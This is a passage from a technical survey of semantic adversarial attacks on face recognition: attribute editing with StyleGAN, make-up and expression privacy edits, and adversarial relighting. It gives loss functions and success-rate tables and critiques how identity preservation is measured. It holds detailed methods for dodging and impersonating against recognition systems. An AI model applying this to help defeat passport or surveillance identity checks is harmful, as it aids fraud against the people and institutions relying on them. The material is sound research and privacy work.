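$$L_{\text{adv}}=1-\cos\big(e(\hat x),\,e(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

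$$L_{\text{stealth}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha_1\big(1-\cos(u_i,v_i)\big)+\alpha_2\|v_i\|_2\Big]$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the edited face becomes more similar to the target, as measured by the network. $L_{\text{stealth}}$ keeps each noisy direction close to the original attribute direction and limits its length. Neither loss compares the edited face with the source face, so neither directly preserves the person's identity.

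At each step only one of the five noise networks learns. The program computes how much each attribute contributes, given the others:

$$\text{gain}_i=L_{\text{adv}}(\text{without } i)-L_{\text{adv}}(\text{with } i)$$

If the loss is 0.70 without the smile and 0.62 with it, the smile's gain is 0.08. The method then updates the network for the attribute with the largest gain. The attack therefore relies on different attributes for different faces, even when the target is the same.

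The program also recalculates the weights of the two losses at every step. With $g_{\text{stealth}}$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$ for their gradients, it solves

$$\min_{\omega_1,\omega_2}\;\|\omega_1g_{\text{stealth}}+\omega_2g_{\text{adv}}\|_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad\omega_1+\omega_2=1,\;\;\omega_1\ge c_1,\;\;\omega_2\ge c_2$$

Suppose the gradients point in opposite directions and have lengths 3 and 1. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 cancel them, so no small step could improve one loss without worsening the other. If the gradients only partly conflict, the solution favours a step that improves both. The lower limits $c_1$ and $c_2$ ensure that both losses keep some influence.

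Jia and colleagues tested transfer on two collections of high-quality face photographs, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ. In each collection, they paired each of 100 source faces with each of 10 targets, for 1,000 pairs. They optimized against two of three recognition networks and tested on the third, at a false match rate of 1 in 100.

| Attack | FFHQ: IR152 | FFHQ: MobileFace | FFHQ: FaceNet | CelebA-HQ: IR152 | CelebA-HQ: MobileFace | CelebA-HQ: FaceNet |
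|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 19.3% | 21.8% | 2.6% | 26.0% | 29.9% | 3.5% |
| Adv-Face | 33.0% | 26.0% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| SemanticAdv | 8.5% | 13.9% | 5.8% | 10.3% | 19.4% | 9.0% |
| Adv-Attribute | 46.3% | 49.9% | 31.9% | 44.3% | 50.2% | 31.8% |

Adv-Face, the strongest of the earlier attacks here, uses a GAN to add perturbations to important regions of the face.

Choosing attributes by their gain adds only 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points to Adv-Attribute's success rate, and recalculating the weights adds 0.3 to 1.6. Most of its lead must come from other parts of the design, such as the StyleGAN codes or the noise networks.

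SemanticAdv did far worse here than in the tests of Qiu and colleagues, where 83.7% to 88.8% of its images transferred. Several differences could explain this:

- Qiu and colleagues transferred only images that had already fooled the first network, while Jia and colleagues count all 1,000 pairs.
- The four networks of Qiu and colleagues had similar designs and the same training photographs. IR152, MobileFace and FaceNet are less alike, and FaceNet differs most.
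- SemanticAdv's transfer depends heavily on when the optimization stops, and Jia and colleagues don't report where they stopped it.

The match threshold, by contrast, should have made SemanticAdv's task easier, because it accepts 1 in 100 strangers, ten times as many as the looser of the two thresholds Qiu and colleagues used. The low figures may mean that SemanticAdv transfers poorly between unrelated networks or that it ran with unfavourable settings, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

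Jia and colleagues also attacked two recognition networks that had undergone adversarial training. On one of them, Adv-Attribute succeeded for up to 61.6% of the FFHQ pairs, more than on any ordinary network. The training didn't necessarily weaken the network, though. SemanticAdv scored between 12.3% and 12.4% on it whichever pair of networks was used to make the images, which suggests that many of the face pairs already matched before editing.

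Adv-Attribute measures realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of real photographs. Lower is better, and Adv-Attribute scored 75 on FFHQ against 138 for SemanticAdv. Because FID compares whole sets, it can't detect when an edit has turned a face into someone else's. The paper assumes that StyleGAN's edits preserve identity.

### Protecting people's own photographs

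The same optimization can also protect the person in the picture. Companies and governments can collect photographs from social media and use face recognition to link them to a name. Editing a photograph before posting it may prevent this, but the edit is only useful to the person if friends still recognise the face. An attacker might not care whether the face still looks like the same person.

CLIP2Protect hides the change in make-up that the user describes in words. After inverting the photograph and adjusting the generator, it optimizes the latent code for 50 steps with three losses:

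$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+0.5\,L_{\text{clip}}+0.01\,L_{\text{latent}}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ moves the embedding towards a chosen other person and away from the user. $L_{\text{clip}}$ uses CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a common space. This loss compares the change from the original to the edited photograph with the change from the word "face" to a phrase such as "tanned makeup with red lipstick", and falls as their directions align. $L_{\text{latent}}$ penalises distance from the starting code. Only the codes for the later layers may change, because changing the early ones gave the user a different face.

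The weight of $L_{\text{latent}}$ largely determines the result. At 0.5, 31.2% of the protected photographs matched the other person, and the FID was 11.6. At 0.01, 76.2% matched and the FID was 27.8. Without the term, 93.6% matched and the FID was 43.2. The make-up style hardly mattered, with success ranging from 74.1% to 79.2% across five styles. As with SemanticAdv, the named attribute seems to disguise a change that the optimizer would make anyway.

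Li and colleagues argue that edits confined to make-up affect too little of the face to transfer well. Their method, GIFT, uses no description and searches the whole F space. To preserve identity, it penalizes differences from the original in the outlines of the eyes, nose, mouth and other regions. In one example they show, the face changes identity without this penalty. Two people can have similar outlines, so the penalty only partly protects identity.

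They also compared the latent spaces. W gave the best transfer but the worst FID, 42.1. F reached an FID of 31.3 with nearly as strong transfer, and W+ did worse than F on both measures. Perhaps W transfers well because a change to $w$ alters every layer at once, so the search has to make the whole face more like the target's. That would help against any recognition network, but it would also make the photograph look less like the person in it.

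Later methods mostly use diffusion models. *DiffAM* (2024) transfers make-up, and MAP, the method in *Machine Pareidolia* (Le and Woo, 2026), changes the expression, usually to surprise. The usual test uses 1,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ and 332 from LADN, a make-up dataset. Each method is optimized against three recognition networks and tested on a fourth, at a false match rate of 1 in 100. An attack succeeds if the fourth network matches the edited face to the chosen other person. The first four columns show results for CelebA-HQ, and the average covers both datasets.

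| Method | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | MobileFace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 7.3% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 12.7% | 4.6% |
| TIP-IM (pixel noise) | 54.4% | 37.2% | 40.7% | 48.7% | 50.1% |
| CLIP2Protect | 81.1% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 75.3% | 64.9% |
| DiffAM | 92.0% | 63.1% | 64.7% | 83.4% | 77.9% |
| GIFT | 95.7% | 92.5% | 63.5% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| MAP | 93.3% | 79.0% | 72.4% | 92.5% | 88.5% |

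Le and Woo leave GIFT out of their version of this table, where it would have come slightly ahead of MAP. They include it in an identification test, which measures how often the chosen person comes first in a search through about 500 faces. In their results, GIFT succeeded for 33% of photographs on average and MAP for 52%. Li and colleagues had reported 57% for GIFT. The two papers give identical figures for CLIP2Protect and TIP-IM, so they presumably used the same test. GIFT ranks above MAP if Li and colleagues' figure is used, and below it if Le and Woo's is.

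An edited photograph can match somebody else and still match its owner, so a match with somebody else doesn't mean that the photograph is protected. The threshold for IR152 is a cosine similarity of 0.167, or an angle of about 80°, and the embeddings of two strangers are typically about 90° apart. Turning a photograph's embedding 10° towards a stranger's is therefore enough for a match, but the embedding is still only 10° from where it started, so the photograph would very likely match its owner too. GIFT and MAP can have this problem because their losses reward similarity to the other person without penalizing similarity to the owner.

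Identification tests are more informative because a search ranks faces by similarity. On LFW, a collection of press photographs, CLIP2Protect kept the right person out of first place for 82.2% of photographs but out of the top five for only 58.5%, so someone who checked five candidates would still have found the right person about two times in five.

The threshold in the usual test also makes these methods look more effective than they are. On IR152 with one target person, MAP succeeded for 95.4% of photographs at a false match rate of 1 in 10, 80.3% at 1 in 100, and 60.5% at 1 in 1,000. NIST's guidelines require 1 in 10,000 or better. In the same experiment, leaving out the change of expression raised success at 1 in 100 to 85.0% but worsened image quality. Here too, the visible edit mainly serves to disguise the attack.

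Newer methods address some of these weaknesses. *MASQUE* (2025) confines the make-up to chosen parts of the face and doesn't need another person to impersonate. *FaceAnonyMixer* (2025) still inverts the photograph into a GAN's latent space, but counts a success only when the result no longer matches the person photographed. *Flux-Guard* (2026) reports higher success than earlier methods on the four networks in the table, at the same thresholds. It also tests photographs after JPEG compression, blurring and purification. In purification, a diffusion model adds noise to an image and then removes it, which may also remove the protection.

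It is still unclear whether these edits preserve a person's identity. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) warns that changing a face's semantic code, the part of the latent code that describes its overall content, makes the face resemble the target's in shape and structure. A recognition system that matches such a photograph to the target may be responding to a likeness that people would also notice.

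## Entangled attributes and drift of identity or class (2020 onwards)

An edit meant to change only make-up can also change the shape of the face. This entanglement occurs because some attributes are correlated in the training photographs, the generator introduces errors of its own, and the optimization uses both to strengthen the attack.

### Why one change brings others

*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the photographs in CelebA-HQ with 500,000 faces generated by a PGGAN model trained on them. PGGAN was a forerunner of StyleGAN. Age, gender and eyeglasses were correlated in the photographs, where older men wore glasses more often, and the correlations were about as strong in the generated faces. Smiling and gender were unrelated in CelebA-HQ but correlated in FFHQ, so the correlations depend on the dataset.

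Other side effects are harder to attribute to the data. When Shen and colleagues used StyleGAN's original codes $z$ to turn a head far to one side, the skin colour also changed.

An ordinary user may not mind a small leak of this kind, but an attack rewards it. Let $s$ be the strength of an edit and $q_j$ the amount of attribute $j$ in the resulting picture. The gradient that the optimizer follows is

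$$\frac{dL_{\text{adv}}}{ds}=\sum_j\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial q_j}\,\frac{dq_j}{ds}$$

Suppose the edit adds eyeglasses and the target model ignores eyeglasses. The gradient then comes entirely from the edit's unintended changes to age, face shape and anything else that affects the model's output. The less sensitive the target model is to the named attribute, the more the attack depends on these unintended changes.

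### Finding a direction and removing a correlation

To find the direction for eyeglasses, Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and scored each with an attribute classifier. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, and trained a linear classifier on the latent codes of 70% of them. The eyeglasses direction is the unit vector $n$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For PGGAN, linear classifiers trained this way correctly sorted over 95% of the held-out high- and low-scoring faces, and over 75% of the 480,000 faces in between.

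If attribute scores rise in proportion to the distance from the boundary, the inner product of two directions measures how much one edit affects the other attribute. Suppose the unit directions for eyeglasses and age, $n_1$ and $n_2$, have an inner product of 0.4, and that one step along either raises its own score by 1. Three steps along $n_1$ then add 3 to the eyeglasses score and 1.2 to the age score. Projection removes the shared part:

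$$n_1'=\frac{n_1-(n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2}{\sqrt{1-(n_1^\top n_2)^2}}$$

Here that means subtracting $0.4\,n_2$ and dividing by $\sqrt{0.84}$, or 0.917, to restore the length to 1. Each step along $n_1'$ adds 0.917 to the eyeglasses score and nothing to the age score, so three steps add 2.75 and 0. Each step keeps much less of the intended change when the attributes nearly coincide, only 0.44 of it at an inner product of 0.9.

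In Shen and colleagues' examples, making a PGGAN face older also made it look male, and subtracting the gender direction largely prevented this.

Projection guarantees only that a linear approximation of the age score stays constant. The generator is nonlinear, so the age visible in the picture can still change. In StyleGAN's W space, the directions are already almost perpendicular, so projection has almost nothing to remove, yet making a face older still tended to add glasses. Longer edits also cause more drift. Fewer than one in a million random codes $z$ lie more than 5 units from a given boundary, so a long edit soon reaches codes that were rare in training. Shen and colleagues found that faces generated from such codes stopped looking like the same person.

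Projection also cannot subtract an identity direction, because it needs a labelled attribute, and much of what distinguishes two faces, such as the spacing of the eyes, has no label in these datasets.

Shen and colleagues used a face recognition network to measure the effect on identity. In the table, 0 means no change and larger numbers mean less similar faces.

| Attribute edited | PGGAN | StyleGAN, original codes | StyleGAN, W |
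|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

In W, adding or removing glasses apparently changed identity more than aging did. The score doesn't show whether the edit altered the face behind the glasses or the network was oversensitive to glasses.

### Controls for single features

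In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) looked for less entangled controls among the style variables of StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's successor, because each one acts on a single feature map. On a scale where 1 means that every number affects at most one attribute, the style variables scored 0.75, W scored 0.54 and the original codes scored 0.31.

Wu and colleagues use 10 to 30 example faces to find a style variable that controls an attribute. For each variable, they measure how far the examples lie from the average face, in standard deviations, and divide the mean of those distances by their spread. If grey-haired faces average 3 on one variable with a spread of 0.5, the ratio is 6, and that variable probably controls grey hair. A variable with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2 has a ratio of only 0.5, which makes it a much weaker candidate.

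They found a clean single-variable control for 16 of 26 attributes. The other ten included youth, chubbiness and high cheekbones. Qiu and colleagues had counted changes of age and chubbiness among their identity-preserving edits, but StyleGAN2 apparently can't change either one without changing other attributes.

Wu and colleagues compared methods by editing faces until a classifier's score for the target attribute had risen by a set amount, then averaging the changes in its scores for other attributes. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, changing a single style variable affected other attributes less than moving along an InterFaceGAN direction, which sometimes changed the person's identity when adding lipstick.

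An attacker gets this benefit only by changing one or a few variables. Poursaeed and colleagues optimized all the style variables together, and even if each variable changes only one attribute, changing thousands at once can still produce a different face. With real photographs, an attacker also faces the trade-off between exact inversion and easy editing again, and edits looked least natural in style space.

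In *Everything is There in Latent Space*, Parihar, Dhiman and colleagues (2022) instead remove the correlation from the examples. They paste the eyeglasses from one photograph onto another. This gives two pictures of one person that differ only in the glasses, so age can't vary with them. An encoder turns both pictures into latent codes, and the method finds the direction that best fits the differences across ten pairs. They use several pairs partly because the encoder alters some subtle attributes. Pasting doesn't work for age, so they make the older faces with another editing network, whose side effects could carry over.

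### Limiting each attribute separately

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, tried to preserve identity by limiting how far an attack can move along each attribute. The attack uses five InterFaceGAN directions $v_i$ in StyleGAN:

$$w'=w+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\delta_i v_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big(\frac{\delta_i}{\varepsilon_i}\Big)^2\le1$$

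The limits $\varepsilon_i$ are 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.8 for smiling and 0.2 for gender. An attack may use one attribute's full limit if the others stay at zero, or half the limit for each of four attributes.

Pérez and colleagues chose these values by looking through StyleGAN's output for settings that gave high-quality faces that "arguably" still showed the original person. They ran no human study and acknowledge that the resulting region may not be tight.

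The attack was tested on 5,000 of 100,000 faces generated with StyleGAN, each treated as a separate person. It succeeds if the recognition network matches the edited face to one of the other 99,999 faces instead of its own original. Because the faces are generated, there are no inversion errors. The attack runs PGD on the five numbers $\delta_i$, with 10 steps and 10 restarts, and moves $\delta$ back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step exceeds the limit.

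The table shows the percentage of faces that each network still recognised. The two FaceNet models differ in their training photographs.

| Attributes the attack may change | ArcFace | FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | FaceNet (VGGFace2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 84.9% | 76.9% | 71.0% |
| Eyeglasses only | 95.6% | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| Age only | 98.9% | 95.9% | 93.8% |
| Pose only | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
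| Smile only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Gender only | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The five single-attribute attacks on ArcFace succeeded on at most 6.2% of faces in total, while the attack that combined attributes succeeded on 15.1%. At least 8.9% of the faces therefore resisted every single-attribute attack but not the combined one.

All three networks were weakest on eyeglasses. Pérez and colleagues conclude that the networks rely too heavily on glasses, but add that people also struggle to recognise someone who has just started or stopped wearing them. The ranking of attributes depends partly on the limits chosen for how much each could change. Gender had the smallest limit, so its last place is weak evidence of how the networks would handle a larger change.

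Recognition accuracy under attack also fell as the number of identities grew, from around 85% with 5,000 to around 70% with a million.

The overall limit matters even more. Allowing eight times the movement reduced ArcFace's accuracy to 4.1%, but Pérez and colleagues warn that any increase beyond the original limit could change who the face shows. Their test with a quarter of the movement is more useful because it shows whether the models still fail if the original limits were too loose. ArcFace still failed on 1.7% of faces, and the two FaceNet models failed on 4.6% and 6.7%.

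Another attack, FAB, looked for the smallest change that would fool each network. It fooled ArcFace on all 5,000 faces, but its changes stayed within the limits on only 3, whereas PGD fooled ArcFace within the limits on 753. FAB's changes were therefore often far from the smallest possible, so their size is poor evidence of how robust the networks are.

StyleGAN left artefacts in some faces, especially in extreme poses. It also handled children badly, because a small movement along the age direction changed many of a child's features at once. Latent distance did not always match visual resemblance, since some of FAB's edited faces resembled the original despite a large distance and others looked little like it despite a small one.

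Pérez and colleagues also tried to prove robustness with randomized smoothing, which replaces a network's answer for a face with its average answer over many random edits of that face. If the average gives the leading identity probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the answer can't change for any edit whose size, relative to the spread of the random edits, is at most

$$\tfrac12\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

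where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give 1.28. If the random edits have a standard deviation equal to each attribute's limit, that guarantee covers the whole permitted region.

The networks achieved such guarantees for very few faces. Pérez and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks would fool them, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a successful attack exists. The averaging also undermines the purpose of the limits. With five attributes and that amount of noise, a typical random edit is about $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ times the permitted size, so the average includes many faces that may no longer show the same person.

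### Checking identity with the kind of model under attack

Many face editors discourage drift with an identity loss, which compares embeddings before and after the edit:

$$L_{\text{id}}=1-\cos\big(e(x'),\,e(x)\big)$$

If $e$ comes from the target model, this loss directly opposes a dodging attack, which succeeds by making the two embeddings differ. Using the loss to check identity after the attack is no better, because every successful dodge would look like a change of identity.

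In an impersonation attack, a test of identity similarity can accept an edited face that has drifted away from the original person. If two people's embeddings are 90° apart, an edited face halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. *Envisage* (2026), a method for previewing nose surgery, requires a similarity above 0.65 to accept an output as the same person, a threshold this face would pass for both people.

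Training on a similarity score also makes the score less informative. *LAFR* (2025), a method for restoring damaged face images, reports that training on an ArcFace identity loss improved the ArcFace-based score but harmed image quality. In the tests of *MYSTIQUE* (2026), which transfers one person's face to another picture, the face-swapping tool InSwapper scored higher than a real photograph of the target person. *MYSTIQUE* therefore reports its main results with a recognition network that none of its losses used.

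If the target model rejects an edited face but a second recognition network, which the attack never used, still accepts it as the same person, the target model has probably made an error. If both reject it, the edit may have changed the person's identity, or the attack may have transferred to the second network. Transfer is common enough to matter, and the eyeglasses results suggest that networks share weaknesses.

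The second network also needs calibration. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) compares its scores with scores for real pairs of the same person and for pairs of different people matched by gender and race, then repeats the main tests with another network.

Even an independent network's identity scores may not match human judgements. In *FED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for editing facial expressions, automated measures of identity computed on the face alone agreed with people 54% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and ArcFace agreed most often.

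*LaTo* (2025) reports that ArcFace scores conflicted with human preferences in 46% of cases. It reduced this to 7% by subtracting a penalty when the editor makes a larger or smaller change than the instruction calls for. If an instruction calls for a change of 0.4 and the editor makes one of 0.1, the penalty is $(0.3/0.4)^2$, or 0.56. But the 46% is not an error rate for identity alone, because participants judged the scores in light of the instruction, and a perfectly preserved face could lose points if the editor had done nothing.

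Limiting latent distance requires no recognition network and adds almost no computation. However, Pérez and colleagues found that latent distance is often a poor measure of resemblance. The limit is therefore more useful for restricting an attack than for showing that the attack preserved identity.

Asking people whether two pictures show the same person is the most direct way to check whether an edit has preserved identity. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) collected 555,000 human annotations on synthetic faces, including judgements of this kind, and used them as the standard for testing recognition networks. However, *AlignFace* (2026) criticises similarity measures that assume a universal observer, because perceptions of faces vary between populations.

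Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, argue that strangers miss subtle features that friends would notice, so only the person pictured, or people who knew them, judged the results. The judges gave one overall preference that also covered image quality and how well the image followed the instruction, so the study doesn't isolate identity. The right judge depends on the use. A friend is the right judge of a photograph edited to protect someone's privacy, but an officer who has never met the traveller is the right judge of an attack on a passport check.

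### How much current editors drift without an attacker

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors that follow written instructions. Each editor made four successive changes to photographs of celebrities, and a recognition network compared every result with other photographs of the same celebrity. For most editors, the average similarity over the four edits was 22% to 33% lower than before editing. For Flux-Dev, it was over 80% lower.

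On CelebA, excluding Flux-Dev, the average loss was 19% to 28% for hair changes and 32% to 53% for pose changes. The recognition network may account for part of the pose loss, since turning a real head can also lower the network's score.

The editors also made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. Several turned hair brown or straight when asked for a bob cut, or added a handlebar moustache when asked for mutton chops. Such errors were more common for men, especially dark-skinned men, and for older people. A language model identified the changes, and its descriptions agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time, so some of the recorded errors are probably mistakes by the language model.

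Drift accumulates with repeated editing. Ren and colleagues found that similarity to the original person fell from about 0.71 after one edit to 0.53 after four with GPT-Image-2, and from 0.65 to 0.50 with NB2, another commercial editor. They work for Phota Labs, which sells a system for preserving identity, but the decline agrees with the results of Nair and colleagues.

None of these editors was designed to fool a recognition system, but their edits already cause much of the identity change that a dodging attack needs. The success rate of an attack built on one of them therefore means little without the rate for the same edits before optimization. High similarity scores can also indicate a problem. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), which tests previews of cosmetic surgery, points out that a high score may mean the editor failed to make the edit.

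### When an object changes class

Editing an image of an object can change its true label even if the generator alters only one attribute. Adding stripes to a horse may produce a zebra, and making a cup taller and narrower may produce a vase. The label changes because the edited attribute helps define the class, so controls that separate attributes better would not prevent it.

An edit is more likely to change an image's true class when the classes are fine-grained. A dog with a different coat colour is still a dog, but ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, and coat and ear shape help to tell them apart. An attacker who optimizes texture or shape against such a classifier will tend to find the features that separate similar breeds, which are often the features people use too. Changes to lighting or background are safer, as are changes to parts that vary freely within a class, such as a car's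 wheels. Wu and colleagues found 913 style variables with local effects in a StyleGAN2 model of cars, most of them acting on windows or wheels.

A second classifier has the same weakness for objects as a second recognition network has for faces. If it agrees with the target model, the object may have changed class, or both models may have made the same mistake.

In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) edited signs of an eye disease in retinal scans and checked more carefully whether the result still showed the same eye. A separately trained network compared each edited scan with its source, at a threshold that accepted at most 0.1% of pairs from different eyes. The researchers counted only cases in which this network had correctly matched two real scans of the eye, which excluded some of the network's own errors. Four clinically trained readers also judged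 240 pairs each without knowing which method had made the edits.

All three editing methods produced realistic scans and made the requested changes about equally well. One of them, SDEdit, adds noise to a scan and then removes it under a new description. But when Posada and colleagues tuned SDEdit only for realism and successful editing, the readers more often judged that the original and edited scans showed different eyes than the same eye. For the other two methods, the readers did about as well as on real pairs. Weaker SDEdit edits preserved the eye better and lost little realism or editing success.

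## Relighting faces to defeat recognition (2021 onwards)

Changing the lighting on a face alters neither the spacing of the eyes nor the shape of the nose, so lighting is better suited than age, make-up or hair to edits that must preserve the person's identity. In *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) searched for lighting that would prevent a recognition network from identifying a face.

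### A physical model of light on a face

The brightness of a patch of skin in a photograph depends mainly on its albedo, its surface normal and the light. Albedo is the share of light that a surface reflects, which is higher for pale skin than for a dark eyebrow. The surface normal is the direction that the patch faces. For a matte surface, which scatters light equally in all directions, the image is

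$$I=R\odot f(N,L)$$

where $R$ holds the albedo of every pixel, $N$ the normals and $L$ the light. The function $f$ gives the shading, the amount of light that each patch receives.

Spherical harmonics describe the light arriving from all directions as a sum of smooth patterns on a sphere, much as a sound is a sum of tones. Matte surfaces blur the finer patterns away, so nine coefficients are enough. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, put the resulting error in pixel brightness at about 1%. For a patch with normal $(n_x,n_y,n_z)$, and leaving out some fixed constants, the shading is

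$$L_1+L_2n_x+L_3n_y+L_4n_z+L_5n_xn_y+L_6n_xn_z+L_7n_yn_z+L_8(n_x^2-n_y^2)+L_9(3n_z^2-1)$$

Raising $L_1$ brightens the whole face. If $y$ points upwards, lowering $L_3$ darkens surfaces that face up, such as the forehead, and brightens those that face down, such as the underside of the nose. The formula depends only on which way a patch faces, so the nose never casts a shadow on the cheek.

### Optimizing the light

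The albedo-quotient attack estimates the normals and the original light $L$, then relights the photograph with

$$\hat I=\frac{f(N,L')}{f(N,L)}\,I$$

The attack multiplies each pixel's brightness by the ratio of its new shading to its old shading, so it does not need to estimate the albedo. If a cheek pixel has a brightness of 120 and its shading falls from 0.8 to 0.4, its new brightness is 60. The method works less well where the original image is very dark. Raising a pixel's shading from 0.05 to 0.5 makes it ten times brighter and amplifies any noise in it by the same factor.

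The attacker looks for the light that makes the relit face least similar to the original:

$$\min_{L'}\;\cos\big(e(\hat I),\,e(I)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|L'-L\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $e$ is the target network's embedding, and $\varepsilon$ limits the change in each of the nine coefficients. The attack takes ten steps, each moving every coefficient by $\varepsilon/10$ in the direction that lowers the similarity.

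The predictive attack replaces this search with a network that outputs the adversarial light in one step. It has three parts. One estimates the original light and encodes the face, another turns the encoded light into an adversarial one, and the last renders the face under it. Zhang and colleagues first trained the estimating and rendering parts as an ordinary relighting system on CelebA-HQ. They then fixed those parts and trained the middle one to minimise

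$$\cos\big(e(\hat I),e(I)\big)+\frac1n\|\hat I-I\|_1$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels. The pixel penalty takes the place of $\varepsilon$ in keeping the change small. In a "dynamic" version, the face itself sets some of the middle part's weights, so that different faces can receive different light.

### How much recognition suffered

Zhang and colleagues optimized the lighting against FaceNet and also tested the relit faces on two other recognition networks, ArcFace and CosFace. They used 16 photographs of each person from CelebA and VGGFace2, keeping eight unedited as references and relighting the other eight. This design is sensible because a recognition system has to match a new picture against an older one.

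They report the AUC instead of an attack success rate. The AUC here is the probability that a random pair of photographs of the same person scores higher than a random pair showing different people. The table shows the results on CelebA.

| Light | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.961 |
| Random, ε = 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.942 |
| Optimized, ε = 0.2 | 0.984 | 0.917 | 0.932 |
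| Optimized, ε = 0.4 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.849 |
| Random, ε = 0.8 | 0.951 | 0.877 | 0.884 |
| Optimized, ε = 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.733 |
| Predicted in one step (dynamic) | 0.963 | 0.853 | 0.867 |

At $\varepsilon=0.4$, FaceNet ranks the wrong pair higher about 10% of the time, up from 0.35% on the original photographs. These figures come from the AUC, which averages over every match threshold, including many that no operator would choose, so they don't measure how many people would get past a real system.

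Optimized lighting harmed recognition far more than random lighting with the same limit. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of optimizing, because ten optimization steps can push every lighting coefficient to its limit, while random changes average half the limit.

The relit faces also transferred unusually well. At $\varepsilon=0.8$, the two networks that the attack had never used did about as badly as FaceNet. The predicted light lowered the AUC by about 0.09 for these two networks and 0.03 for FaceNet, although the two were less accurate to begin with. Perhaps all three networks learned from photographs with similar lighting. But one would also expect transfer this complete if the new light obscured features that any observer needs to recognize a face.

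Letting the predicted light depend on the face lowered FaceNet's AUC on VGGFace2 only from 0.932 to 0.916 and made no difference on CelebA.

### Light from below, and a real lamp

Zhang and colleagues looked for the most damaging lighting directions by rendering a sphere under the original and the adversarial light and marking the point where the two renderings differed most. With limits of 0.1 and 0.2, these points clustered at four positions around the centre. With limits of 0.4 and 0.8, they appeared at many more positions, notably on the lower part of the sphere. The networks may have seen few faces lit from below, since the sun and most lamps are overhead.

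They also reproduced one adversarial light in a laboratory. A robotic arm moved a bulb around a volunteer until the light, as estimated from the camera's picture, matched the computed one. FaceNet gave the original photograph a similarity of 0.71 to a reference picture, the digitally relit version 0.31, and the photograph under the real lamp 0.59. The lamp therefore produced about 30% of the drop that digital relighting did. A single bulb can't produce every lighting pattern that nine coefficients describe, and real faces shine and cast shadows. The test shows that real light can lower the similarity score, but with only one volunteer and no match threshold, it doesn't show that the lamp would have hidden anyone's identity.

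### What nine numbers cost

SemanticAdv varies 401,408 weights, and a search in StyleGAN varies 512 numbers in W or 9,216 in W+. The albedo-quotient attack varies nine. In return, it keeps the photograph almost perfectly where the light doesn't change. With $L'=L$ the quotient is 1 and the output is the original picture, so there is no inversion error. The quotient also applies equally to all three colour channels, and it varies smoothly wherever the face does, so moles, eyebrows and the outlines of the lips stay where they were. (The predictive attack gives up part of this advantage, because a network redraws the face.)

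Relighting lowers the success rate less than one would think from the numbers, at least for dodging. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares relighting with pixel noise directly. Its attack, AIR, protects a photograph from face-swapping models, which extract a person's identity from one picture and put it into another. AIR optimizes the light against eight face recognition networks and never uses the face-swapping model itself. An attempt succeeds if the original person is no longer the swapped face's closest match among 1,000 people.

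Without any attack, 1.6% of swaps by the face swapper MegaGAN failed in this way. Relighting alone, with only seven free coefficients, raised the failure rate to 53.6%. Pixel noise alone raised it to 44.4% when limited to 2% of the brightness range, and to 62.8% when limited to 5%. Combining relighting with the weaker noise raised it to 79.6%.

Neither group tried impersonation, which probably needs more freedom to vary the image. Almost any large change in lighting moves a face's embedding away from the original, but few changes move it towards a specific other person's. When Qiu and colleagues could vary only one attribute value, they impersonated the target with one face in 1,280.

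*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to keep face recognition from identifying people, includes the relighting attacks of Zhang and colleagues. It also describes attacks that disturb the light patterns 3D face scanners project to measure depth. In *Lighting is Unreliable*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) relit videos of faces to mislead software that measures heart rate.

### When shadow hides the face

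Relighting a face counts as an adversarial edit only if people can still recognise the person. The person's identity doesn't change, so in one sense the label never does either, but nobody can recognise a face that is nearly black. If shadow covers the eyes and half the mouth, a failed match may be the only reasonable output.

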